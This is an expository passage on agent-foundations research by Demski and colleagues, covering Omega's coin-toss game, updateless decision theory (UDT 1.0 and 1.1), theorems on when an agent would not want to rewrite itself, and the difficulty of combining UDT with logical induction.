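An agent can fail this test because of how it makes decisions. Suppose Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands on heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands on tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying looks like a pure loss, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that expected to play this game would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

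AIXI also updates its beliefs after each percept, so a computable agent that reasons the same way would want to make this rewrite if it foresaw the game. Demski and colleagues instead study updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. A UDT agent pays the $10, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at once and never has to trust a later decision. UDT 1.1 also violates the Vingean Principle, since a powerful agent can't realistically work out every choice in advance.

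Another version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. It knows which choice it is making, but it doesn't remember the first when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. It may therefore choose red twice and get $5 instead of $10.

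Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent must have no coordination problems of this kind, and each modification can change its response to only one observation and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also know that it will follow UDT 1.0 in its later decisions, but the result comes closer to the Vingean Principle because the agent doesn't have to know what it will choose.

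The paper acknowledges that one of its assumptions nearly violates the principle again. The agent must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be, or else overestimate it. A chess player would have to know how good its next move will be before choosing it. The agent must also reason about its own expectations, which raises the problems that probabilistic reflection tries to solve.

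These theorems show when an agent has no reason to change its way of choosing, but not when it will find useful improvements. They also leave out the benefits of faster code, because they assume that the environment doesn't reward or punish the details of how an agent thinks. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had a similar limitation.

Demski and colleagues also doubt that an agent can learn the full value of a permanent modification. Its effects may continue forever, so the agent will never have seen all of them.

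### Combining logical induction with action

Demski and colleagues would like to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are a poor basis for commitments. The inductor has done little computation by then, so those beliefs may be almost arbitrary. An updateless agent that kept acting on them could ignore everything it worked out later.

An ideal agent would use its later conclusions unless it had a good reason not to. Suppose Omega's coin is biased and the agent sees several practice tosses before the game. If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay, because the coin is fair on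 average. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an agent treat the results of its own computations this way.

Another difficulty is the number of possible situations. An agent's choice can depend on everything it believes, and its beliefs change as it computes, even if it observes nothing new. To plan for every situation, it would need to assign probabilities to statements that list all its future beliefs. But at any time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a complete list of those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements.

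Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified form, Bayesian logical induction, which adds rules for such long statements. This would let an agent treat a change in its beliefs as a kind of observation. Demski and colleagues think further conditions would be needed for the agent to reason sensibly about the consequences of its actions. For example, its expected value for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expected values. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would lead to a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with limited computation, though they expect even this theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".
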